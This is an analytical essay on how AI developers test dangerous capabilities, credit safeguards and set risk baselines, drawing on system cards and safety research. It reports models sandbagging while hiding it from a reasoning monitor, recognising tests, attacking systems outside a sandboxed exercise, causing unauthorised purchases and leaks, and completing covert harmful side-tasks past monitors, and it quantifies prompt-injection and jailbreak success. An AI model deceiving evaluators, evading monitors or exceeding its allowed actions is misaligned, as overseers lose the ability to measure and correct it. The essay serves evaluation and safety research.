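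Testing both the fully trained and helpful-only versions of a model can show whether it is unable to do a task or only unwilling. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version tried but fell well short, so the model lacked the ability as well as the willingness. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated.

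Outside testers depend on which version of the model the company gives them. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. That is mediocre for a safeguard, since the best models refuse over 90%, but a tester who had only this version would still learn little about what the model knew on two-thirds of those prompts.

For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version and two protected ones, and switched off its filters for the ability tests. It gave the security company Gray Swan a version with safeguards on, which was the right one for measuring how often instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack the model. When the attacker had 15 attempts, at least one succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

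Published scores may also reflect an access level that most users don't have. *Path to Astra*, for example, reports cyber results from the access OpenAI planned to offer for defensive work, not from the default product. Such results are closer to what the model can do without safeguards, but they overstate what an ordinary user can do with the public product.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make a test's results misleading even if the model never refused anything. To do this, a model would first have to realise that it was being tested, and current models often do. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that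 low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

OpenAI also checked whether it could detect sandbagging. It told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform without getting caught when told to, but not that it has ever done so unprompted.

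Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging by having a model grade 500 transcripts from the biology tests and 300 from the cyber tests for signs of it. None scored above 1 out of 10, which is mildly reassuring. But such an audit can find only what appears in the transcript, and Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity suggest that some awareness of being tested doesn't appear there. In one simulated conversation about emotional support, the internal readings described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

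OpenAI's next models made the scores harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on their November system card, notes that results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly while signs of test awareness increased. He worries about sandbagging, though he says his worry is more general than specific to these scores. A small drop could also come from more refusals, chance or a real loss of ability, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

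If OpenAI finds that a model sandbags, its framework allows it either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to work from a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored otherwise. Both responses require OpenAI to notice the sandbagging first, and its experiment with Astra casts doubt on whether it would.

### Which training counts as a safeguard?

It makes sense to leave refusal training out of a pre-mitigation test, because a developer can make a version of the model without it and an attacker might get round it. Filtering of dangerous material from the training data is harder to leave out, because there may be no unfiltered version to test.

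O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some without a safeguard and some with one, which was to filter text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the filtered topics and did no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this, for more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after the main training. However, they could still use dangerous information when it was supplied with the question, for example by a search tool.

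The unfiltered models in this experiment are true pre-mitigation versions. Training a second model is affordable at 6.9 billion parameters, but a frontier developer would have to repeat its most expensive training run to get the same comparison. The next best option is to test the filtered model with whatever an attacker could give it, such as a search engine. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a filter would protect well against an attacker who retrains the model, but much less against one who pastes the missing papers into the prompt.

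Alignment training is even harder to remove for a test. Refusal training limits what a dangerous person can get from a model, but the training that guards against harmful conduct by the model itself is also part of what makes it that model. OpenAI lists "value alignment", meaning that the model consistently applies human values, among the safeguards it might rely on. But OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra "spans the entire training stack", including the choice of training data, so a version without this work would be a different model.

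Developers can switch off the safeguards around the model, such as its instructions. In simulated office work, OpenAI compared models with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. Removing the policy made much less difference to Astra, apparently because more of its caution comes from training. Its 3.4% rate is therefore not a true pre-mitigation figure, since it still depends on safety training, which developers cannot switch off.

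Instructions mattered more in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An assessor asking how Astra behaves "without safeguards" would get very different answers from the office test and the hacking test.

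Another approach is to assume that alignment has failed and measure what the model could then do. Anthropic used a test called LinuxArena, which instructs a model to complete an ordinary computing task and a harmful one without a monitor flagging its actions as suspicious. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13% with it on. Much of this success came from an automated search for the most effective instructions, so elicitation matters here as much as in biology. The monitor stayed on throughout, so the test measures what the model could do if its alignment failed while monitoring remained in place.

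For misalignment, the most useful meaning of "pre-mitigation" seems to be the chance that the model would succeed if it tried, since estimating this doesn't require a model that was never aligned. To estimate risk, an assessor also needs the chance that the model would try, which is what alignment training is supposed to change.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

Because tests can err in both directions, a developer often can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. The usual rule is to treat the threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule that out. OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-5 in 2025. According to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm but took "a precautionary approach". As a precaution, OpenAI also treated Astra as High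 in biology, and said that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change that classification. Anthropic takes the same approach to its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

The reasoning behind the rule is a comparison of costs. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the model really has the ability, *L* is the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when

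*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is a hundred times *C*, a developer should act on any chance above 1%. *C* is fairly modest at the lower thresholds because companies have already built filters and monitoring for earlier models.

At the higher thresholds, *C* can be very large because it may include a halt in development. The companies seem to want more evidence before they declare such a threshold crossed. OpenAI decided that it need not treat Astra as Critical in biology because the model did not reach the chosen level on any of the four current tests. However, OpenAI set three of those levels provisionally, based partly on a survey of 14 experts. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

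It is hard to describe either threshold as ruled out. A higher *C* could justify requiring a higher *p*, but *L* is higher too, since OpenAI associates its Critical biological threshold with millions of deaths. A company that applies the cautious rule only at the lower threshold needs to explain why *C* rises faster than *L*. Anthropic took a middle course by adding filters that restrict access to advanced biology research without declaring the threshold crossed, and it kept the filters for the 5.1 models.

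Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, and acknowledges that its filters will therefore block some harmless requests. These filters trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Access programmes for vetted users reduce the problem, but only for people who apply and are accepted.

The rule also gives developers less reason to measure how capable a model is. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. This saves effort and may not affect the immediate decision. But a model that barely reaches the threshold gets the same label as one that far exceeds it, even though a safeguard failure would be much worse with the more capable model.

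## When may an assessment take credit for a safeguard?

Once a company treats a threshold as crossed, its case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. An assessor may count a safeguard as lowering the risk if it meets four conditions:

- It is in place in the setting that the assessment covers.
- Somebody has tested it against the kind of attacker in the threat model.
- It does not fail on the same occasions as the other safeguards in the estimate.
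- The company will keep it working for as long as the assessment applies.

Company policies already contain most of this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI chooses a way to measure each safeguard and decides what result would be good enough. It might measure refusals by how often a red team (people hired to attack the safeguards) succeeds with given resources, account bans by how many new accounts the team can open undetected, and patching by how long OpenAI's staff take to fix a new jailbreak.

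Anthropic has loosened its promises about maintaining safeguards. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to re-approve them at least once a year. Under version 3.4, it promises either to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe or to report noteworthy deviations, usually in a later Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months, so a safeguard could lapse for months before outsiders heard about it. Anthropic does say it should try hard to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but an assessor who relies on a safeguard in an old report should check that it still exists.

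### How the attacker changes the answer

A safeguard can meet all four conditions for one attacker and none of them for another.

| Source of the danger | Safeguards that can earn credit | Safeguards that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of the public product | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, account bans | Any that are missing from the version or platform in use |
| Insider | Limits on access, internal monitoring | Product filters and bans, and refusal training if the insider can get a version without it |
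| Weight thief | Security before the theft, filtering of the training data | Filters, monitoring, bans and refusal training |
| Internal research use | Isolation of research systems, monitoring of the runs it covers | Filters and monitoring that exist only on the product |
| Anyone who downloads published weights | Filtering of the training data | Security, filters, monitoring, bans, patching and refusal training |

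With ordinary users, the most likely mistake is to rely on evidence from a different product. A partner company that offers the model on its own platform may use different filters, so Anthropic's 2025 policy required Anthropic to document how the model would meet the same criteria there. OpenAI likewise accepts that its assessment of a model's safeguards may no longer apply once customers can fine-tune the model (train it further) or download its weights.

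The 2025 policy promised strong controls against employees without access to the systems that process model weights, but not against those who have access or can request it. An assessor could therefore credit those controls against a salesperson but not against an engineer who works with the weights. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends restrictions that would apply even to a company's chief executive.

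A weight thief runs the model on other computers, where the company's filters, monitoring and bans do nothing, and can probably train away the refusals. What remains is the security that may prevent the theft. The total risk therefore has two parts:

total risk = risk through the product, with its safeguards + probability of theft × risk from the stolen copy, without them

Model A from the earlier example would help ten people a year succeed without safeguards, and 0.1 with safeguards that stop 99% of the attempts. If there is a 5% chance that thieves steal the weights and publish them at the start of the year, theft adds about 0.5 successes a year, five times as many as the product does. Improving the product's safeguards from 99% to 99.9% would cut the total only from about 0.6 to 0.51.

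An assessment may take credit for security only against thieves the security can stop. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covered terrorists, organised criminals and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. That reason depends on the model's capabilities, so it would not hold for a later model that could meaningfully help a state do harm.

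For internal research, an assessment can take credit for monitoring only where the monitoring covers the activity in question. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run.

Published weights are the hardest case because the developer can't patch, monitor or recall a copy on someone else's computer. Anthropic's 2025 policy acknowledged that a model might be unable to pass the policy's misuse tests if the company released the weights or gave untrusted users access to unmoderated fine-tuning. An assessment can still take credit for filtering the training data, but the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that filtering protects better against retraining than against someone who supplies the missing texts when using the model.

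### Counting refusals twice

Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks without safeguards, and refusals halve this to 30%. An assessor who mistakes the 30% for the model's ability without safeguards, and halves it again to account for refusals, will report 15%. The true figure is 30%, so the assessor has understated the risk by half.

This mistake is easy to make when different teams supply the numbers. One team tests the ordinary product and reports 30%, and another reports that refusals halve the success rate. Both teams are right, and the error arises only when a third person multiplies their results. Writing "refusals on" beside the 30% would prevent it. (An estimate of 15% could also be correct, if the second halving came from a separate filter that stops half of what the refusals let through.)

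Double-counting can also happen without multiplication. Suppose the company's threshold is 40%. It tests the model with refusals on, gets 30%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold and needs no safeguards. The company has then used the refusals to exempt the model from the rules that would have required it to test and maintain them. If a jailbreak defeats the refusals, users get a model that can do 60% of the tasks, and the company may have nothing else in place. Likewise, the nuclear filters in the first section would have dropped out of the safety analysis if the analyst had credited them from the start.

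*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two arguments a developer can make. The first is that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm, and the second is that safeguards stop people from using an ability the model has. A test score from a model with its refusals active can't support the first argument and only weakly supports the second. In 2025, OpenAI stopped rerunning its capability tests on safeguarded models, calling the practice a "flawed approach" to showing that safeguards work.

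The threshold version is probably more dangerous. A reviewer can find the extra multiplication by retracing the calculation, but a company that has placed its model below the threshold may never write a safeguards report for anyone to review.

### Layers that fail together

Companies usually rely on several safeguards at once, an approach called defence in depth. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, an attack gets past both 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If they fail on exactly the same attacks, it gets past both 10% of the time, and the second layer is worthless. For two layers with the same miss rate *p*, the general formula is

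joint miss rate = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their failures. With *p* at 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times *r*. Even a correlation of 0.1, which sounds small, nearly doubles the joint miss rate to 1.9%.

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis, a method dating from the 1990s, to decide which protective layers to count in a risk calculation. The analyst first estimates how often an initiating event happens, such as the failure of the gauge on a fuel tank. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed, and compares the result with a target.

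*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that a protection layer must meet three requirements before it can enter the calculation. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. It must be able to prevent the accident on its own, which includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. And there must be documents to prove all this. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which reviews these analyses, would refuse credit for an operator's response to an alarm if the operator relied on the ordinary control system's sensor or had other urgent tasks.

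Companies often broke these rules. After petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005 and the vapour exploded, fuel companies sent HSE their analyses of similar tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to share a level sensor or a controller.

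One company estimated that its tank-gauging system would fail 0.5 times a year. It then took credit for the alarms on the same system, assuming they would fail to prevent an overflow 30% of the time. This cut the estimate to 0.15, but an alarm can't warn anyone if the gauge it relies on has failed, so the correct figure is still 0.5. The same company cut its estimate by a further factor of ten for staff training, fire alarms and emergency procedures, which the reviewers thought it should not have counted. Other companies cited low staffing twice, first to argue that nobody was likely to be near the tank and then to argue that an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone.

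By default, the UK guidance in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives a control system no credit as a protective layer if its failure starts the accident. Likewise, the simplest approach is to assume that an operator whose error starts the accident will not respond correctly to the alarm. A company can relax these rules if a detailed analysis shows sufficient independence.

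The same default would suit AI. If a scenario begins with a jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals, the assessment would give no credit to a filter built from the same model until the developer had shown that the filter catches that jailbreak. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for layers that would each catch what earlier ones missed. That is the right aim, but the policy did not specifically require the company to measure how often the layers failed together.

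Recent measurements suggest that similar AI layers fall well short of independence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied software that checks an AI agent's actions before they run, such as a command to delete a database. Some of the checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text. The results for 560 actions that the software ought to block were:

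| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. An assessor who multiplied their miss rates would have underestimated how often both missed an action by a factor of almost five. Using a second judge from another company may not solve this, since Yang found no clear advantage in mixing vendors. Part of the overlap arises because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise, but an action that both judges miss does the same damage whatever the reason.

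Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole set, either. Adding rules about cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three AI judges together had let through. A company that reports only each safeguard's own accuracy therefore leaves out the more important number, which is how much the safeguards miss when used together.

There are reasons to be cautious about the good result for rules and judges. The attacks in the tests were not adapted to the checks, and a real attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. On one of the three collections of test cases, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. On another collection, from a different research group, every layer missed most cases, and rules and judges were only about halfway to independence.

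Whether an assessment may take credit for a check also depends on what happens after the check raises a concern. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted referrals as catches or misses. Under the chemical industry's rule, a referral would count as a catch only if someone was available to read it and act in time.

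*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports tests of a seven-layer stack against attackers who adapted. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, estimates based on tests of single layers understated how much the stack let through. Developers should therefore attack the assembled stack and use that result, even if the figures for the separate layers look good.

The overlap may also grow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, a developer that has measured the overlap between two AI monitors would need to measure it again after upgrading them.

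For techniques meant to keep a model's own goals safe, the case for shared failures is more theoretical. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven such techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability, and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The assumption about independence therefore matters far more than the exact failure rate of any one technique.

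### Defences outside the company

Some protections come from society rather than from the developer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen out dangerous sequences, and software makers can patch the flaws that hackers exploit. These defences usually operate whether or not the new model exists, so an assessment should include them in its estimates of risk both with and without the model.

Suppose nobody screened DNA orders, and two attacks a year would succeed without the model and ten with it, so the model adds eight. Now suppose screening stops half of the attacks in both cases. One attack a year would then succeed without the model and five with it, so the model adds four.

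An assessor who counts the screening only in the world with the model gets an increase of three (5 − 2), which is too low. Counting it only in the baseline gives nine (10 − 1), which is too high. An assessor can also count the screening twice. If experts already had screening in mind when they estimated that five attacks would succeed with the model, halving their estimate to account for screening gives 2.5, and an increase of only 1.5 (2.5 − 1).

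The answer of three would be right if the defence existed because of the model. For example, a developer might use its model to find software flaws and get them fixed before hackers could exploit them. The patches would then exist only in the world with the model. A developer that wants this credit has to show that the flaws would have stayed open otherwise, which is difficult when others are using rival models to look for them.

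Outside defences have to meet the same conditions as the developer's own. Screening does little if the attacker can order from a supplier that doesn't screen, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Outside defences may also be weakest against the most harmful threats. For the new pathogens covered by its Critical threshold, OpenAI expects "few available societal safeguards".

### The cost of giving no credit

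An assessor could avoid all these mistakes by assuming that every safeguard fails. This assumption is right for measuring a model's ability or deciding how well to guard its weights, but it usually makes the estimated risk from a protected product much too high.

Reporting only results without safeguards also hides differences between developers. Suppose two companies have models that can do 60% of the dangerous tasks. One company has no safeguards, and the other has safeguards that stop 99% of what would have succeeded, which lowers its figure to 0.6%. If both report 60%, a regulator can't tell which product is safer. Spending more on monitoring wouldn't lower either company's reported figure. Only making the model less capable would, although OpenAI points out that reducing risk does not generally require this.

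Cautious adjustments also compound. If an estimate multiplies five quantities and the assessor doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. False alarms also harm safety, because people who have seen several are more likely to ignore a real one.

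A sensible compromise is to limit the credit to what the evidence supports. In the chemical industry, an ordinary control system that counts as a protective layer can get credit only for reducing risk by less than a factor of ten, according to Chambers. An AI assessor could similarly use the confidence interval from a test to limit the credit. In the earlier example, one attack in 100 got through, which suggests that the safeguards reduce risk a hundredfold. But the true share could plausibly be as high as 5.4%, so the assessor would claim only about an eighteenfold reduction. The developer would have a reason to run more tests, because the results could justify more credit.

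### Arguing for credit in a safety case

A developer can use a safety case to argue that a safeguard deserves credit, and others can check the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The scope matters a great deal for safeguards, because a case that covers only ordinary users may be useless against someone who steals the model.

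Clymer and colleagues worked through an example for an imaginary AI assistant. The threat is a novice with less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates the risk from the assistant without safeguards, then estimates how much the safeguards reduce it. The risk added compared with a world without the assistant must stay below a set limit.

To measure the safeguards, a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The calculation then treats safeguards as a delay:

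time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent getting past them

For example, suppose a novice needs 300 answers and an unprotected model would supply ten a day, so the work takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the total is 90. If 40 out of 100 would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only five for 90, the safeguards stop 35 of the 40 who would otherwise have got all their answers, even though every safeguard can be beaten.

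This method makes it harder to count a safeguard twice. Account bans, for instance, would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer leaves them out of the main test and tells the attackers when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how many hours it takes to get a new one, and the developer adds that time to the main result, so the estimate counts the bans only once.

Clymer and colleagues also don't assume that the layers fail separately. They simulate what would happen if somebody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets an answer to any question, and the assistant behaved as though it had no safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The hypothetical developer has time to act because it promises to fix any such problem within one month or restrict access. This argument works only for harms that require weeks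 of help, because if a few answers were enough, the damage could be done before the developer noticed the jailbreak.

The developer must also keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks, and some will share or sell the ones they find. The red team may buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a real attacker could.

Laying out the argument like this gives a reviewer specific claims to dispute. In the example, the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours in the real product, but in the test it also patches after every three successful requests. This makes the tested safeguards stronger than the real ones, because an attacker with a working jailbreak in the real product could ask hundreds of questions before the daily patch. Clymer and colleagues justify the difference by supposing that experts think a novice would gain nothing from answers beyond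 the first three each day. A reviewer who doubts this can ask the developer to rerun the test with the real patching schedule and see how much credit the safeguards still deserve.

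## Should the baseline be a fixed year or the present?

A developer that has credited its safeguards correctly still needs a baseline to work out how much risk its model adds. A baseline tied to a particular year can go out of date.

### Which thresholds name a year?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the year 2021 twice, including in the High threshold for biology and chemistry. The tools of 2021 predate ChatGPT, so the baseline is roughly a world with search engines and textbooks but no capable chatbots.

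OpenAI also uses a baseline earlier in the process, when it decides which dangers to track. One of its criteria is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that existing tools, without frontier AI, could not produce the same outcome at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that attacker. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example, but the same sentence refers to what people can "currently" do, so it is unclear whether a laboratory device released in 2024 would count as an existing tool.

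OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. On a strict reading, only the first model to remove a bottleneck would cross the threshold, because the bottleneck would no longer exist when later models arrived. OpenAI clearly doesn't apply it that way, but a date would have ruled out that reading. The Critical threshold avoids the problem by describing an ability outright, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

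Anthropic uses 2023 as the baseline year in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Unlike OpenAI's baseline, this one includes some AI.

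The fixed date was added recently. In Anthropic's April 2026 version, the threshold covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams, with no baseline. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to fit the threat better, and probably added the footnote with the date then. A fixed date is useful because the present already includes the abilities of earlier models. If Claude Mythos 5 can already replace world-class experts in a few areas, as Anthropic thought possible in June, a later model with the same ability would not count as replacing anyone if the baseline were the present.

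Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set its misuse levels by whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Additional" implies a comparison, but the levels did not include a baseline year. For AI research, the framework compared the pace of progress with historical rates.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework placed a model at the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. A model that gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario was only high-risk. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

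"Uniquely" sensibly excludes harms that people could cause anyway, but without a baseline date, it also excludes harms that people could cause with last month's models. Suppose one company releases a model that makes a certain attack possible, and Meta finishes an equally capable model a month later. Meta's model isn't unique, so on a strict reading it doesn't reach the critical threshold, even though it doubles the number of places where an attacker can get help. Meta's newer condition, that a model substantially contributes to a threat scenario, is easier to meet.

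| Threshold | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical weapons (High) | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity (High) | "Existing" bottlenecks, no year |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (Critical) | The pace of progress in 2024, or no comparison if the model is a superhuman researcher |
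| Anthropic, known weapons | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Expected progress without AI's help, and the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much |
| Google, misuse (September 2025) | No stated year |
| Meta, critical threshold (version 1.1) | Whatever else could enable the scenario, no year |

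### How small steps add up

Suppose an attacker using the tools of some baseline year has a 10% chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 20% relative to the previous model. The company has promised stronger safeguards once a model doubles the attacker's chance.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Compared with the baseline year | Compared with the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
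| 1 | 12.0% | × 1.20 | × 1.20 |
| 2 | 14.4% | × 1.44 | × 1.20 |
| 3 | 17.3% | × 1.73 | × 1.20 |
| 4 | 20.7% | × 2.07 | × 1.20 |
| 10 | 61.9% | × 6.19 | × 1.20 |

Against the fixed baseline, the fourth release crosses the threshold. Against the previous release, no model ever does, and by the tenth release an attacker succeeds more often than not. In general, if each release multiplies the chance by *g* and the threshold is a multiple *T*, the fixed baseline catches the drift at the first release *n* for which

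*gⁿ* ≥ *T*, or *n* ≥ ln *T* ÷ ln *g*

With *g* at 1.2 and *T* at 2, this gives 3.8, so the fourth release is the first to cross.

With the present as the baseline, a company that releases models more often is less likely to trigger its own rule, even if it isn't trying to avoid the threshold. If it had saved up the same improvements for one big release, that release would have crossed the threshold under either baseline. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models "more often than ever".

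Small increases are also harder to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 3,800 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 12% success rate from a 10% one, but only about 175 to tell 20.7% from 10%. A company that compares each model with the last could therefore truthfully report "no significant increase" every time while the risk grew sixfold.

One possible compromise is to compare each model with the tools available a year earlier. Developers would then gain nothing by splitting an improvement across several releases within the year, because the comparison covers the whole year's growth. But if an attacker's chance of success rose by 50% a year, it would more than double in two years without ever triggering a rule based on doubling. Any moving baseline allows growth below some rate to continue indefinitely.

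### What a fixed year costs

A fixed-year baseline becomes harder to recreate as time passes. Researchers can no longer give test subjects the internet of 2021. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and a biology student starting a course today may have learned much of the subject from a chatbot. This makes it difficult to choose a control group for a human trial. Anthropic's 2023 baseline may be somewhat easier to recreate, since a company can store an old model and run it again. But the best models of 2023 belonged to several companies, which don't keep old models available forever.

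For some thresholds, an assessor doesn't need to recreate the conditions of the baseline year. Anthropic's question about novel weapons is mostly about whom a team would have had to hire in 2023. Specialists can answer that from memory, without laboratory work, although it gets harder as their memories fade.

A fixed year also holds constant technology that has nothing to do with AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper and easier to use since 2021, a novice with a new model will do better than a novice in 2021 partly because of the equipment, but the comparison will attribute the whole improvement to the model. An assessor could avoid this by comparing novices who use the model with novices who have today's equipment but no AI. That baseline changes with other technology but doesn't rise with each new model, so it seems better than either a fixed year or the present for most misuse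 thresholds. OpenAI's phrase "without access to frontier AI" comes close to this baseline, though its example of 2021 makes the intended meaning less clear.

The most serious objection to a fixed baseline is that it may require safeguards that no longer change what attackers can do. Suppose an attacker had a 10% chance of success in 2021, has a 30% chance today with tools that anyone can download, and would have a 31% chance with a company's new model if it had no safeguards. The chance with the new model is about three times the 2021 chance, so under a 2021 baseline the company must protect the model heavily. But even perfect safeguards would only lower the chance to 30%, preventing about 10 of the 310 successes expected among 1,000 attackers.

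The safeguards may still be justified, because ten successful attacks may be well worth preventing. The company can't do much about the 30% if attackers get it from downloadable models. But if they get it from the company's own older products, the company can add safeguards to those too, and a baseline that takes those products as given would hide that option.

I think much of the disagreement goes away if companies use the two baselines for different decisions. A fixed baseline, or one without AI, is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need attention, because that decision shouldn't depend on how gradually the danger arrived. A present-day baseline is better for working out what a particular safeguard would achieve. In the example, the company would report that an attacker's chance of success has tripled since 2021 and that the new model accounts for one percentage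 point of the increase, since readers need both facts.

### When AI does the research

Automated AI research is a harder case because the model being assessed can change how fast all later models improve. The main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one until people can no longer keep up with the risks.

A model reaches High, one of OpenAI's two thresholds, if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the same researchers in 2024. The date matters because OpenAI's researchers now work with coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) throughout the day. A new model might add very little to last month's productivity, but a comparison with 2024 counts the whole accumulated gain.

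A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of this pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

Anthropic also has two routes. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. Anthropic has defined "dramatically" in three different ways this year:

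- In February, it meant fitting two years of progress at the pace of 2018–2024 into one year.
- In April, it meant double the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.
- In July, it meant double that expected pace and also double the fastest pace that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

"Double the pace" means making two years' progress in one. If some measure of AI development normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity is different, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. It rewrote the February wording in April partly because readers could confuse the two.

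The July revision settled what happens if AI is doing a great deal of the work but overall progress isn't speeding up. Suppose we measure progress in points per year on some index:

- The pace was 10 points a year in 2018–2024, and Anthropic never saw a faster sustained pace before AI began to help.
- Easy improvements have since run out, so people working without AI would now manage only 4.
- With AI's help, the pace is still 10.

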